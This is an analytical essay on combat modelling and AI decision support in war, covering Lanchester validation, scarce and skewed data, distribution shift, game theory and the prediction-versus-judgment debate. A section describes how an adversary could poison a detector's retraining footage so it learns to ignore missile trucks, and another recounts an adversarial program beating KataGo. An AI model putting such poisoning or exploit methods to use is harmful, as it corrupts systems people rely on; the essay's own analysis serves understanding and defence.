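Combat models can behave much less regularly once they include decisions. In the RAND report *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) studied a simple model in which the sides send reinforcements according to the state of the battle. They found that making one side stronger could make its result worse. They linked these reversals to mathematical chaos in the model and showed that reversals can also occur in larger models.

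An invented example shows how starting with more units can leave a side with fewer at the end. Two sides of 1,000 units fight under the square law, and each unit destroys enemy units at a rate of 0.2 an hour. One side also has 300 units in reserve, which it sends in at the first hourly check that finds fewer than 820 units left. After an hour it has 819, so it sends the reserve and wins with about 762 units left. If it had started with 1,010, it would have 829 after an hour, hold the reserve back for another hour, and win with about 720 left, 42 fewer than before.

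A single reversal does not make a model chaotic, but a campaign model may contain hundreds of such rules for both sides. The journal version, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), points out that few modellers claim to predict the result of a battle, but many say that their models can show which of two forces or systems is better. That claim depends on additional combat power never making the result worse in the model. A staff that uses a simulation to compare courses of action relies on much the same assumption. If a plan with one more battalion scores lower, the cause may be a real drawback, such as a crowded road, or a rule in the model that was triggered an hour later. The staff can rerun both plans with small changes to the inputs to see whether the ranking stays the same.

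### Why few campaign models have been validated

Verification checks that a program does what its designers meant it to do, and validation checks that its results match the world. The Dupuy Institute, an American organization that compiles data on historical battles, says that verification is common and validation much rarer. Its *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests of Lanchester's equations against its data, eight of which outsiders carried out without its knowledge. None could establish the square law, and none could really establish the linear law either. The institute has its own combat model and so some interest in the failure of a rival approach, but the outside tests are harder to dismiss. One of them, *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004), used detailed daily records of two of the largest battles of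 the Second World War. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) likewise concludes that neither law fits the Ardennes data, and proposes a new form of the equations.

Lanchester's square law assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy unit. It could still describe two lines of tanks firing at each other in the open, but over a whole campaign most units are out of contact most of the time. The poor fit is a problem because, as Lucas and Turkes note, models of warfare widely use Lanchester's equations and their extensions to calculate losses.

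Modellers have few wars to test their models against. A campaign model may have dozens of adjustable settings, such as how fast a division advances against light resistance, which is enough for a modeller to make it reproduce almost any single campaign. To test the model properly, the modeller has to check whether the same settings also reproduce a campaign that was not used to choose them. In 1997 a writer at the Dupuy Institute could list only five combat models that anyone had validated, each against a narrow set of cases. One was tested against the German campaign in the west in 1940, and another against 73 Easting, a tank battle in the 1991 Gulf War. A later article from the Dupuy Institute describes a model that had been compared with three historical cases. Its ground combat matched, and the writer had seen no more thorough validation in 25 years, but nobody could validate its treatment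 of air attacks on supply lines.

Wars also differ too much for a model's success on one to transfer easily to another. A model that reproduces the fighting in the Ardennes, with its winter forests and fuel shortages, has not been tested on a front where small drones monitor every road.

The records are poor as well. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) reports that researchers completed the computerized database for the Ardennes in 1989, more than forty years after the fighting, and the one for Kursk in 1996, more than fifty years after. Units under attack don't log their losses by the hour. Clausewitz complained that the facts of past wars are seldom fully known and the motives even less so, partly because commanders conceal them. Modeling how commanders decide requires a record of those motives.

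In *The Base of Sand Problem*, the RAND analysts Davis and Blumenthal judged the Pentagon's whole approach to developing and using combat models "fatally flawed". They circulated their first draft in 1990, so the criticism may no longer apply to every office it targeted. Unvalidated models still have uses. Probasco and colleagues note that people value them for structuring a decision and challenging a commander's assumptions. Robust decision-making, for example, uses models to find the conditions under which a plan fails.

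### Scarce data

Machine-learning systems find patterns in examples, so programmers don't have to write the equations of combat, but for many military questions there are hardly any examples. Probasco and colleagues contrast the enormous number of social media posts a system could analyze with the number of uprisings it might be used to predict, which is hundreds at most. Collecting more posts about the same uprising doesn't increase the number of uprisings the system can learn from.

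Scarcity makes a system's success rate, like its calibration, hard to measure. If a program would have warned of nine out of ten past uprisings, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from about 56% to nearly 100%, even if the ten cases are a fair sample and the designers did not adjust the program to fit them. Probasco and colleagues think traditional intelligence analysis is more valuable than AI where observations are this scarce, because an analyst can draw on a richer understanding of the particular case. However, an analyst's success rate is open to the same doubt because it rests on the same small record.

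Developers sometimes use simulated data where real data about war is lacking. This works well for missiles, tanks and ships, because engineers understand the physics and can check a simulation against test firings. If the simulated missile lands 200 metres from the real one, they correct the model and fire again. Simulations of how a society responds to a coup or an invasion can't be checked this way, because nobody can stage these events repeatedly. A system trained on such a simulation therefore learns the assumptions about people built into the simulation.

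### Skewed data

A large data set can mislead if it over-represents some places or people. Suppose drones spend 80 hours over the northern half of a front and 20 over the southern half, and report 40 vehicles in the north and 10 in the south. In both halves, that is one vehicle for every two hours of watching. A program that counts reports without counting hours will estimate that four-fifths of the enemy is in the north. More data from another month of the same flights would make the error look better supported.

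CSET lists sensor availability, deception and social media among the sources of bias in data about war. Commanders' data on their own forces can also be skewed. Some units have poor radios and report their positions late, while one sensor may send so much data from a single area that both people and software rely on it too heavily. Some adversaries are better than others at avoiding intelligence collection, so few sightings may mean a small force or one that hides well. A social media platform's users may differ from the population in age and politics, and what people post does not reliably predict what they will do. Probasco and colleagues conclude that forecasts of violent uprisings based on social media sentiment deserve scepticism.

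An analyst can correct for skew if there is a record of how the data were collected. In the drone example, dividing by the hours flown is enough. It is much harder to correct for vehicles that the enemy has hidden too well for any drone to find.

### Distribution shift

Even a large and balanced data set describes only the time and place it came from. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the situation in which people use it. Models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Software that classifies the mood of texts in one dialect of Arabic may misclassify texts in another.

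Probasco and colleagues illustrate the problem with overhead pictures of floods in Houston, Orenburg in Russia and Liers in Germany. A model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston learns from that city's roofs, street plans and vegetation. It may rely on features that go with flooding in Houston but are absent in Liers. Probasco and colleagues say only that such a model would not necessarily do well in the other places, and they do not report any measured loss of accuracy.

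War makes large shifts between training data and real conditions likely, because armed forces collect most of their data in peacetime and need the software most in a crisis. Assaad and Williams imagine a system trained on peacetime civilian data to predict an adversary's movements. If the adversary is preparing to attack, it may behave in ways that are absent from that data. Ordinary testing can easily miss this problem. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time in normal conditions and 60% in a crisis, and 1% of the test cases come from crises. Its overall score will be 94.7%, almost the same as its score in normal conditions.

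Records also go out of date even when the model stays the same, as a record about the site of the Minab school apparently did. Retraining helps with gradual change, but in the first days of a war there is very little new data to retrain on.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers are trying to make systems flag inputs that are unlike their training data. The simplest method sends cases to a person when the model's confidence is low. Another measures how far an input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation. A third trains several models separately and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

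None of these methods is dependable. Image classifiers can assign high confidence to pictures of things that were not in their training data, because they have to divide their confidence among the categories they were trained on. Models built to estimate how typical an image is can fail too. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that several such models, after training on photographs of animals and vehicles, scored pictures of house numbers as more typical than pictures of animals and vehicles. Researchers have since found ways to avoid that failure, but a detector that can distinguish animals from house numbers may still miss a smaller change, such as a familiar truck carrying a new type of radar.

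More fundamentally, these methods examine the input, which can look the same even when its meaning has changed. A column of armoured vehicles driving towards a border for an exercise may look exactly like one driving there to invade. If a system has seen twenty such columns and all were exercises, the twenty-first will look familiar even if it is an invasion. Comparing pictures cannot reveal the difference, but other evidence, such as field hospitals moving forward, might.

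False alarms also limit these detectors. At Maven's 6 million pages a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of familiar pages could produce up to 60,000 needless warnings daily. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but let more unfamiliar material through. At the start of a war, much of the input may be unfamiliar, so a detector that works properly could flag most of it. That would be a useful general warning to rely less on the system, but the staff would still have all the original reports to work through.

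### The complexity AI adds and the clutter it removes

Assaad and Williams argue that AI decision support adds three kinds of complexity to decisions about going to war.

**Interactive and nonlinear complexity** comes from the links between components, which let an error in one spread to others. Suppose an image model labels a bus as an armoured vehicle. Fusion software attaches the sighting to a known enemy unit, a language model generates a summary saying that the unit is advancing, and a planning tool recommends moving the reserve. An officer then sees a map, a summary and a recommendation that agree because they all rely on the same mistaken label. Tracing the recommendation back to the bus could take longer than the officer has to decide.

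**Software complexity** arises because these systems learn from data and work with probabilities. Users can't fully predict the outputs and often can't find out how the system produced them. Assaad and Williams say that a machine's purpose and capabilities limit this unpredictability, but a system that can only nominate targets can still nominate the wrong one. The limits are very wide for a language model that summarizes reports, flags targets and answers any question an officer asks.

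**Dynamic complexity** comes from the speed and scale at which organizations develop and deploy AI. Rules and safety checks fall behind, and a system may combine data of very different ages. For example, a map might show one vehicle from a five-minute-old drone picture and another from a six-hour-old satellite picture. Unless the map shows the age of each sighting, both look equally current, even though the second vehicle could now be 180 kilometres away if it has been moving at 30 kilometres an hour.

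A headquarters without AI has these problems too. Rumours spread from one report to the next, staff officers can't always explain their hunches, and paper maps mix old sightings with new ones. The fair comparison is therefore between headquarters with and without AI. Madison and colleagues argue that military decision-making has already become too complex and fast for one person to follow, which is why commanders rely on staffs. Assaad and Williams themselves accept that AI can sort through large amounts of data in minutes.

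Software can also remove some friction. For example, the Pentagon says that with Maven, people no longer have to move detections between systems by hand. If each detection goes through eight manual transfers that are each 99% accurate, about 8% of detections pick up an error. A single workflow could remove nearly all of those errors. But a manual copying error usually affects one detection, while a fault in the shared system can affect every detection and every headquarters that uses it at once.

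Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) describe a related danger, the "fragility trap", in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*. They argue that armed forces adopt AI mainly to respond faster, and that a command system tuned for speed may not recognize an unexpected event but will keep recommending decisions rapidly. They propose exposing such systems to small, deliberate shocks so that they learn to handle larger ones. Their argument is theoretical, and Assaad and Williams reason from a hypothetical system, so neither paper shows how often these failures would occur.

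Software seems easiest to justify when it gathers, sorts and displays reports, because officers can check the originals. Assaad and Williams's argument is strongest when one model's output feeds another and nobody sees the steps between. An exercise could test both arguments by giving the same reports, including one false sighting, to staffs with and without the software, then recording how much work each staff gets through and how long it takes to find the error.

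## An opponent who adapts

Unlike a storm, an enemy may change course in response to a staff's plan. In the three-plan example, the staff scored every plan with the same chances of a weak, medium and strong enemy. That makes sense if the enemy's strength is already fixed. But if the opposing commander expects the bold plan and still has reserves to move, he will move them, and the bold plan will score −9. The chance of a strong enemy then depends on which plan he expects, so the staff can't settle the probabilities before picking a plan.

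Rector, a US Army major, describes how this circle appears in a headquarters. The operations planner wants a prediction of what the enemy will do before drafting a plan, but the intelligence planner wants to see the plan before making that prediction. Rector calls this a "Catch-22" and says units have no standard method for deciding who goes first.

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices where each side's result depends on what the other side does. Its simplest military models are two-person zero-sum games, in which one side loses whatever the other gains.

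### The Battle of the Bismarck Sea

In early 1943 the Japanese prepared to send a troop convoy from Rabaul, on New Britain, to Lae, in New Guinea. George Kenney, the American general who commanded the Allied air forces there, wanted to bomb it for as long as possible. Haywood (1954) analysed the battle as a game between Kenney and the Japanese commander in *Military Decision and Game Theory*.

Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, sets out the assumptions. The convoy could sail north or south of New Britain, and the voyage took three days either way. Kenney could concentrate his aircraft on only one route, and he would lose a day moving them if he chose wrongly. On the northern route, cloud would hide the convoy for the first day. The southern route would be clear throughout. Science Focus, a university magazine, prints the resulting days of bombing:

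| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| **Search north** | 2 days | 2 days |
| **Search south** | 1 day | 3 days |

For example, if Kenney searches south and the convoy sails north, he loses one day to cloud and another to moving his aircraft, which leaves one day for bombing.

The convoy never does worse by sailing north. If Kenney searches north, it faces two days of bombing on either route. If he searches south, it faces one day on the northern route and three on the southern. Kenney should therefore expect the convoy in the north and search there. He would also search north under the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best guaranteed minimum, because searching north guarantees two days of bombing and searching south only one. Neither side could gain by switching even if it learned the other's choice, a result game theorists call a saddle point.

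Bainbridge treats Kenney as having no preference of his own, because each of his options totals four days across the two Japanese routes. But adding up the days assumes that the Japanese admiral was equally likely to take either route.

Both sides did go north, and the Allies sank all the troop transports and half of their escorts. This is weak evidence for the model because Haywood built it after the battle. *Battle of the Bismarck Sea*, a chapter in a history of the US Army Air Forces, describes a different set of choices from the model's. Kenney's bomber command drew up three plans, one for a convoy bound for Lae, one for a convoy that split on the way, and one for a convoy bound for Madang, where only heavy bombers could reach it. Some days of bombing were also more effective than others. Only the heavy bombers were in range on 2 March, but low-flying bombers joined them on 3 March, when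 one squadron claimed 17 direct hits with 37 bombs.

Codebreaking complicates the example further, because radio intercepts had told the Americans the convoy's starting point, destination and timing. A commander who can read the other side's orders faces a different game from the one in the table. If an intercept had given away a southern route, Kenney could have searched south and bombed for three days. Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, reports that facts revealed long after Haywood wrote bear on the core of his paper. The battle illustrates the reasoning well, but it doesn't show that either commander reasoned this way.

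### Capabilities and intentions

Military intelligence officers distinguish what an enemy can do from what he intends to do. According to a CIA account, enemy capabilities are the courses of action that the enemy can physically take and that would affect the commander's mission. Haywood explained that under US doctrine, a commander was supposed to choose the plan most likely to succeed given those capabilities. Haywood considered this approach conservative and noted that it resembled the solution of a zero-sum game.

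The Bismarck Sea table shows what Kenney could gain or lose by planning against intentions instead. Searching south because he expects the convoy there gains him a day of bombing if he is right and loses him a day if he is wrong. It therefore yields more bombing on average only if the convoy is more likely than not to go south. Kenney would have needed strong intelligence to believe that, since the Japanese had nothing to gain by sailing south.

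Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, defends planning against capabilities. Whatever the enemy intends is something he can do, so a plan that copes with all his capabilities also copes with his intentions. Haywood's example of failing to plan this way was Pearl Harbor, where American plans had not allowed for Japan's ability to bomb Hawaii. But Cantwell concedes that planners seldom have enough forces to cover every enemy capability and still concentrate for an attack of their own. They have to leave some possibilities uncovered, and choosing which ones requires judging how likely each is. The CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* accordingly tells intelligence officers to report the enemy's capabilities and, where the information allows, their relative probability.

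One objection to maximin, raised earlier, is that it gives full weight to a one-in-a-million danger. That objection is weaker against an opponent who can foresee the plan because he, unlike the weather, will look for whatever would hurt it most. The objection is as strong as before when he can't foresee the plan or when the worst case would ruin him too.

Software that predicts the enemy's most likely move helps planners prepare for what the enemy intends to do. It would be much safer if the same screen also showed how the recommended plan performs against the other moves the enemy is capable of making.

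### Two routes and no safe habit

Many games have no saddle point. In one such game, a defender sends supplies along two routes every day but can guard only one, and an attacker raids one of them. A raid on the guarded route achieves nothing. If the raided route is unguarded, the defender loses 3 on the first route or 1 on the second.

| Defender's loss | Raid on first route | Raid on second route |
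|---|---|---|
| **Guard first route** | 0 | 1 |
| **Guard second route** | 3 | 0 |

If the defender always guards the first route, the attacker will raid the second and the defender will lose 1 each day. If he always guards the second, he will lose 3. The defender will therefore lose at least 1 a day with any fixed choice that the attacker can foresee.

The defender can do better by choosing at random with the right odds. If he guards the first route with probability *p*, he loses 3 × (1 − *p*) on average to a raid on the first route and *p* to a raid on the second. The attacker will pick the raid that causes the larger loss, so the defender does best by making the two losses equal. They are equal when *p* is three-quarters, and he then loses 0.75 on average to either raid. Over 100 days he loses about 75 instead of 100. Knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker, provided he doesn't know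 which route the defender has drawn that day.

A pure strategy is a fixed choice, and a mixed strategy is a random choice with set odds. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-person zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a solution in mixed strategies, even if it has none in pure strategies.

The defender needs the right odds as well as randomness. If he tosses a fair coin, he leaves the first route open half the time and loses an average of 1.5 to raids there, which is worse than always guarding it. The attacker does best by raiding the first route on only one day in four, even though he could do the most damage there, because the defender usually guards it.

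The US Navy faced a real version of this problem. *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing*, condensed from a 1953 paper for the Navy, describes a game in which one side distributes merchant ships and escorts among several routes while the other distributes submarines.

Haywood thought that mixed strategies were harder to apply than the rest of the theory, though perhaps useful to small military organizations. Cantwell adds that convoys and flights recur under similar conditions, but battles rarely do. Accountability is also a problem. Even with the best odds, the first route will be unguarded one time in four when it is raided, and few officers would want to tell an inquiry that they had left it unguarded because of a random number.

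Mixing can be worthwhile even on a single day. If the attacker could otherwise foresee the defender's choice, mixing lowers the expected loss from 1 to 0.75. The defender does not need a random draw when secrecy already prevents the attacker from predicting the choice.

The odds also depend on scores that someone has to choose. Cantwell applied the method to Tannenberg, a 1914 battle between Germany and Russia, and a computer program calculated that the Germans should defend along the Vistula 92.3% of the time. He had scored the outcomes by ranking them from best to worst, which doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than the next. In the two-route game, raising the loss on the first route from 3 to 9 leaves the ranking unchanged, but the defender should now guard that route on 90% of days instead of 75%. A defender who kept to 75% would lose 2.25 on average, more than twice what he would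 lose by guarding the first route every day, so a mixed strategy based on bad scores can be worse than a predictable habit.

### What a predictable recommender gives away

A program that always displays its top-ranked option will make the same recommendation whenever the inputs are the same, unless its designers add randomness. If it ranked the two routes by value, it would recommend guarding the first every day.

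The attacker could find this out just by watching. A defender using the three-quarters mix would guard the first route ten days in a row only about 6% of the time, so a run that long would suggest a habit. An enemy with a copy of the program could predict its advice without watching, if he could also guess the inputs. The danger grows when many headquarters share one system, as most US combatant commands do with Maven, because a pattern learned against one may work against the others.

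The fix is simple for two routes. The program calculates the odds, makes a random draw and shows the officer both. But officers can undo the benefit by overruling draws they dislike. If they reject half of the draws for the second route because the first is more valuable, they will guard the first 87.5% of the time, and the average loss from a raid on the second will be 0.875. If they reject all draws for the second route, the loss returns to 1.

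Nobody can calculate reliable odds for a brigade choosing among dozens of plans, because the scores are guesses. A staff can still vary its choice among plans that score about equally well. In the three-plan example, the bold plan's expected score was half a point above the middle plan's, so choosing the middle plan half the time would lower the average score by a quarter of a point. The staff can also ask an officer to play the enemy and try to predict the next recommendation. If the officer usually predicts it correctly, a real enemy might too.

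### Decoys, deception and poisoned data

An enemy who can't predict a decision may still be able to influence the information behind it. Decoys are the simplest way to do this. If an enemy has 20 missile launchers and sets out 60 inflatable copies that look the same from the air, only one in four of an image-recognition model's detections will be a real launcher, even if the model finds every launcher and never mistakes a truck for one. Tests run before the decoys appeared would not reveal the problem, and the model's confidence scores would be far too high.

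Larger deceptions build a false picture from many consistent pieces. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, fake radio traffic and double agents to persuade the Germans that the main landing would come near Calais. German commanders kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings. Many of the reports they received agreed because the Allies controlled the sources. Fusion software could wrongly count such agreement as confirmation, as it could with a repeated rumour.

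Data poisoning targets the examples a model learns from. An army that retrains its detector on its own drone footage lets the enemy affect what the detector learns. In peacetime, the enemy could park missile trucks among ordinary lorries under the same covers. Analysts would label them all as lorries, and the model would learn to ignore the missile trucks. Testing the model on more of this footage wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test labels would contain the same mistake. Checking a sample of the labels against another source, such as an agent's report or an intercepted message, might reveal it. Poisoned data can affect every later decision until somebody finds the fault, whereas a decoy fools a model only while it is on display.

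*A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018) lists an opponent's deception of AI systems, perhaps using AI of his own, as an open research question. People can be deceived too, as the Germans were in 1944. But an enemy who has a copy of a model can try thousands of disguises on it in private, and one that works will probably work on every identical copy. He can't rehearse against a particular staff officer in the same way, and another officer may notice what the first one missed.

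### Changing the problem

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argue that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, a savvy opponent will try to change the problem, perhaps by adopting tactics that are hard to detect or pursuing aims that nobody anticipated. They expect better prediction to lead to more disinformation, and more efficient targeting to lead opponents to present targets that are morally harder to attack. Presenting such targets can succeed even if the software works perfectly, because a model may correctly find a launcher beside a hospital, but someone must still decide whether to strike it.

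Their argument is mainly about incentives, but the Bismarck Sea shows how much an opponent can change in a short time. In January 1943 a Japanese convoy reached Lae under air attack and landed about 4,000 troops. Before the March operation, Japanese staff officers war-gamed it and expected to lose four transports in ten. Over the same winter, Kenney's mechanics fitted B-25 bombers with eight forward-firing guns, and the crews practised low-level attacks on a wreck. Every transport sank in March, and January's results were a poor guide because the Allies had changed how they attacked.

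This is a particularly dangerous kind of distribution shift because an enemy has every reason to look for the change that a system handles worst. Shopping models failed in the pandemic even though nobody was trying to defeat them.

Adapting also burdens the enemy. Decoys take money and labour, new tactics take training, and launchers that move only at night fire less often. Software that forces an enemy into these measures is useful even if it then finds fewer targets. A falling detection rate could therefore mean that the system is failing or that the enemy has gone into hiding, and a staff would need other evidence to tell which.

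### What game-playing AI shows

Computers already beat people at games of bluff, which is the best reply to the worry about predictability. In January 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading poker professionals over 120,000 two-player hands. It had learned a mixed strategy largely by playing against itself.

The basic method also works on the two-route game. After each round, the program calculates how much better each option would have done than the one it chose, and adds the difference to a running total for that option. If it guarded the second route and lost 3 on the first, it adds 3 to the total for guarding the first. In the next round it chooses among the options with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. When two such programs play each other over many rounds, the defender's average choice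 approaches the three-quarters mix, although the program isn't given that mix in advance.

Programs have since mastered games that look more like war. In Stratego, players hide the ranks of their pieces and have to deduce their opponent's from how the pieces move. DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego in 2022. Sokota and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had spent a few thousand dollars training a program that plays it far better than the best humans.

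People are also bad at being unpredictable. In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a machine that beat most people at a simple guessing game by finding patterns in their choices. Walker and Wooders found in 2001 that even top tennis players change the direction of their serve too often to be random. A program can avoid this problem by using a random-number generator. A recommender based on a language model should use one too, because language models tend to favour certain answers when asked for a random one.

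These results show that software doesn't have to be predictable. They are weaker evidence that it would perform well in war, because in poker and Stratego the designers know the rules, the possible moves and the value of winning, and the program can practise millions of times. An enemy general can use moves that nobody has listed. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the opposing force used small vessels to destroy nearly the entire US fleet early on, and the organizers had to restart the exercise.

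How each side values an outcome is also uncertain. Cantwell notes that after the 1991 Gulf War the allies claimed to have met all their objectives, while Saddam Hussein's government counted its own survival as a victory. A program that treated every Iraqi gain as an equal allied loss would have misrepresented Iraq's aims. Human planners also misjudge opponents. Cantwell writes that Allied air planners in the Second World War left Germany's electrical grid alone because they assumed it had as much spare capacity as the American one, when it had far less.

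A determined opponent can find weaknesses even when the rules are fixed and nothing is hidden. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, and theirs won more than 97% of the games. It steered KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged, and human experts then learned to use the same trick without a computer. KataGo had learned from an enormous number of games against itself, but these evidently had not prepared it for an opponent looking for its weaknesses. A military recommender would have far fewer past cases to learn from, and its opponents would not be limited to the legal moves on a board.

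## Prediction, judgment and the case for keeping commanders

Goldfarb and Lindsay, an economist and a political scientist, argue for keeping people in command largely because in war, unlike in Go, someone has to decide what outcomes are worth, such as the value of a bridge and how many casualties are acceptable in taking it. KataGo's programmers never had to decide what winning means, because the rules of Go define it. Goldfarb and Lindsay call deciding what outcomes are worth "judgment", which is narrower than the everyday sense of sizing up a situation well. By "prediction" they mean using available data to fill in missing information, which includes recognizing a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting an attack.

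In the three-plan example, the chances of a weak, medium and strong enemy are predictions, and the scores are judgments. If the commander scores the bold plan's defeat at −12 instead of −9, its expected value falls from 4.7 to 4.1, and the middle plan, at 4.2, becomes the better choice. Better intelligence about the enemy can't show which score is right.

### The argument step by step

Goldfarb and Lindsay start from the premises that machine learning makes prediction better, faster and cheaper, and that a decision also needs data, judgment and action. When a good gets cheaper, demand rises for the goods used with it, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Each new prediction likewise calls for judgment. If a building is predicted to hold a headquarters, for example, the decision to attack it also depends on a judgment about whether it is worth attacking.

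The third premise is that in war, data are poor and aims are contested. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, warn that war may lack the good data and clear judgment that AI depends on. Allies may want different things from the same campaign, and so may a government and its generals. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an apocryphal story about officials who fed their data on the Vietnam War into a computer and asked when they would win. After a weekend, they found a card that read "You won in 1965." A program could calculate correctly and still reach that answer if the data had little to do with what the two sides were fighting for.

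Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that easier prediction will make human judgment more important in war. They also argue from history that earlier shifts to machines created more work elsewhere. Machines first took over much of the acting, by moving troops and firing at a distance, and digital sensors later took over much of the observing. Guided bombs, for example, let smaller forces do more damage, but armies then needed more complex command systems to direct them.

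### Four kinds of military task

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by whether data is plentiful and whether people can define in advance what they want.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

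A depot that orders brake pads has years of records, and everyone agrees that it should neither run out nor overstock. A weapon programmed to destroy launchers also has a clear goal, but if its designers had only a few pictures of this enemy's launchers, it may attack a fuel lorry. In intelligence work, software can list every vehicle that crossed a river last week, but the staff has to decide whether watching the crossing is worth taking drones from another unit. There are few precedents for deciding whether to accept a ceasefire that leaves half the lost territory in enemy hands, and allies may disagree about what would be acceptable.

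A task can move from one cell to another. Supplying fuel is routine while there is enough for everyone. If there is enough for only one of two brigades, someone has to judge which brigade matters more.

Who decides also depends on whether leaders can specify their judgment in advance. If they can, machines can apply it to thousands of cases, which concentrates power at the top. Otherwise, people throughout the force have to judge each case. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the second situation to be common in war, and want junior personnel who understand local politics and can also reprogram software when something unforeseen happens. Few armies could train many people like that. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* suggests that command could also become centralized within an imperfect model if commanders at every level consult the same AI, even though each remains formally free to choose.

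### More valuable does not mean more careful

Goldfarb and Lindsay show that an extra hour of careful judgment would be worth more when predictions are plentiful, but not that anyone will spend that hour. An officer with ten hours a day to review nominations can give 20 nominations half an hour each, but 600 nominations only one minute each.

People also look for substitutes when something becomes expensive. Similarly, if human judgment becomes the bottleneck in a headquarters, its commander has a strong incentive to let software make some of the judgments as well as the predictions.

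Some of these judgments are already built into software, without anyone calling them judgments. Suppose a program flags a vehicle as a possible launcher whenever the probability exceeds 10%. That threshold makes sense only if a missed launcher is nine times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. A threshold of 50% would imply that the two errors are equally bad. The engineer who set the threshold made a judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, perhaps without noticing, and the officer who sees only the flagged vehicles relies on it. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* likewise treats decision-support systems as active participants in a decision rather than passive tools.

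### Whether language models only predict

Goldfarb and Lindsay first published their argument in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. A language model can now draft several courses of action, justify a choice among them, and give a figure for how many casualties a bridge is worth. AI is also used in writing about military judgment. The US Army War College used AI assistance on a foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), and the foreword says that replacing such judgment with faster computation will not bring an advantage.

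Calling a plan written by a language model a "prediction" stretches the word to cover judgment as well. One defence of this usage is that the model learns to predict the next word of a text, so its plan is a prediction of what a competent staff officer would write. In that sense, a model trained on a general's past decisions could also predict how many casualties he would accept next time. With enough examples it might usually be right, although generals make few decisions of that kind.

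The defence also doesn't account for the later stage of training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give answers that people or automated tests rate highly. The raters' preferences, the developer's instructions and the values in the original texts all affect how the model weighs a bridge against casualties. Its trade-offs therefore draw on human judgments, but those judgments may come from people who have no authority over the operation and know nothing about it.

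The claim that machines predict while people judge is therefore out of date. Goldfarb and Lindsay ask who makes the judgments behind any AI system, and when, and that question is still more useful.

### AI in forecasting competitions

AI's results in forecasting support the first premise. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs seasonal cups in which people and programs give probabilities for the same news events, such as whether a government will fall by a certain date. In the summer of 2025 a system from Mantic, a British start-up, finished eighth in a cup with about 60 questions, and an AI system has since won a cup.

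Winning a single forecasting contest involves a good deal of luck. Suppose each of 60 independent events has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 70% every time, and an overconfident one says 85%. If the organizers score both by the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the overconfident forecaster wins whenever 47 or more of the events happen, which is about one time in ten. Repeated high finishes would be much better evidence of skill than one victory.

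These results also weaken the third premise. Nobody has a large data set on the fall of one particular government, yet programs forecast such events well, apparently because language models draw on training on a wide range of political text. Sparse data about a specific kind of event may be less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2020. Programs also don't need to be very accurate to match human experts. In a study of 284 experts published in 2005, Philip Tetlock found that simple extrapolation often matched or beat their political forecasts.

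Cup questions have clear answers that arrive within months, and the forecasters mostly work from public news. A commander, by contrast, faces an opponent who hides his plans and plants false reports. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to eliminate strategic surprise, partly because adversaries corrupt the data. The cup results are consistent with the expected improvement in short-term forecasting, but they do not test whether strategic surprise will persist.

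### Orientation as more than pattern-matching

Goldfarb and Lindsay equate prediction with "orient", the second step of Boyd's loop. Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that Boyd meant much more by the word. Boyd wrote that heredity, culture, past experience and unfolding events shape how people see the world, and that this orientation in turn affects what they observe, decide and do. An officer who knows a town may notice that the market is empty on market day and suspect that the residents expect an attack, but a program that receives only vehicle counts has no information about the market.

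Johnson accepts that machine learning speeds up standardized work such as logistics and collating open-source intelligence, but he denies that it can reliably help commanders understand the strategic environment. He calls the algorithms "static, pre-defined, and isolated". That description fits an image classifier better than a language model that receives daily reports on local politics. But a language model still has only written accounts of the town, and an officer may notice things nobody has written down.

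Johnson's best example is a digital assistant that NATO's transformation command and a team at Johns Hopkins University have been developing to help decide which casualties get treated first. Such a program could predict each person's chance of survival with and without immediate treatment, but it can't determine from injury records whether an allied soldier should go ahead of a more badly wounded civilian. Johnson asks whether soldiers would follow the program's ranking even when the facts in front of them suggested otherwise, and who would be responsible if someone died as a result.

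He also expects the boundary between machine prediction and human judgment to blur, because tired people offload work onto software and competition with rivals pushes armed forces to move faster. A commander may choose freely among the options on the screen without knowing which options the software left out.

### Hunter and Bowen on abduction

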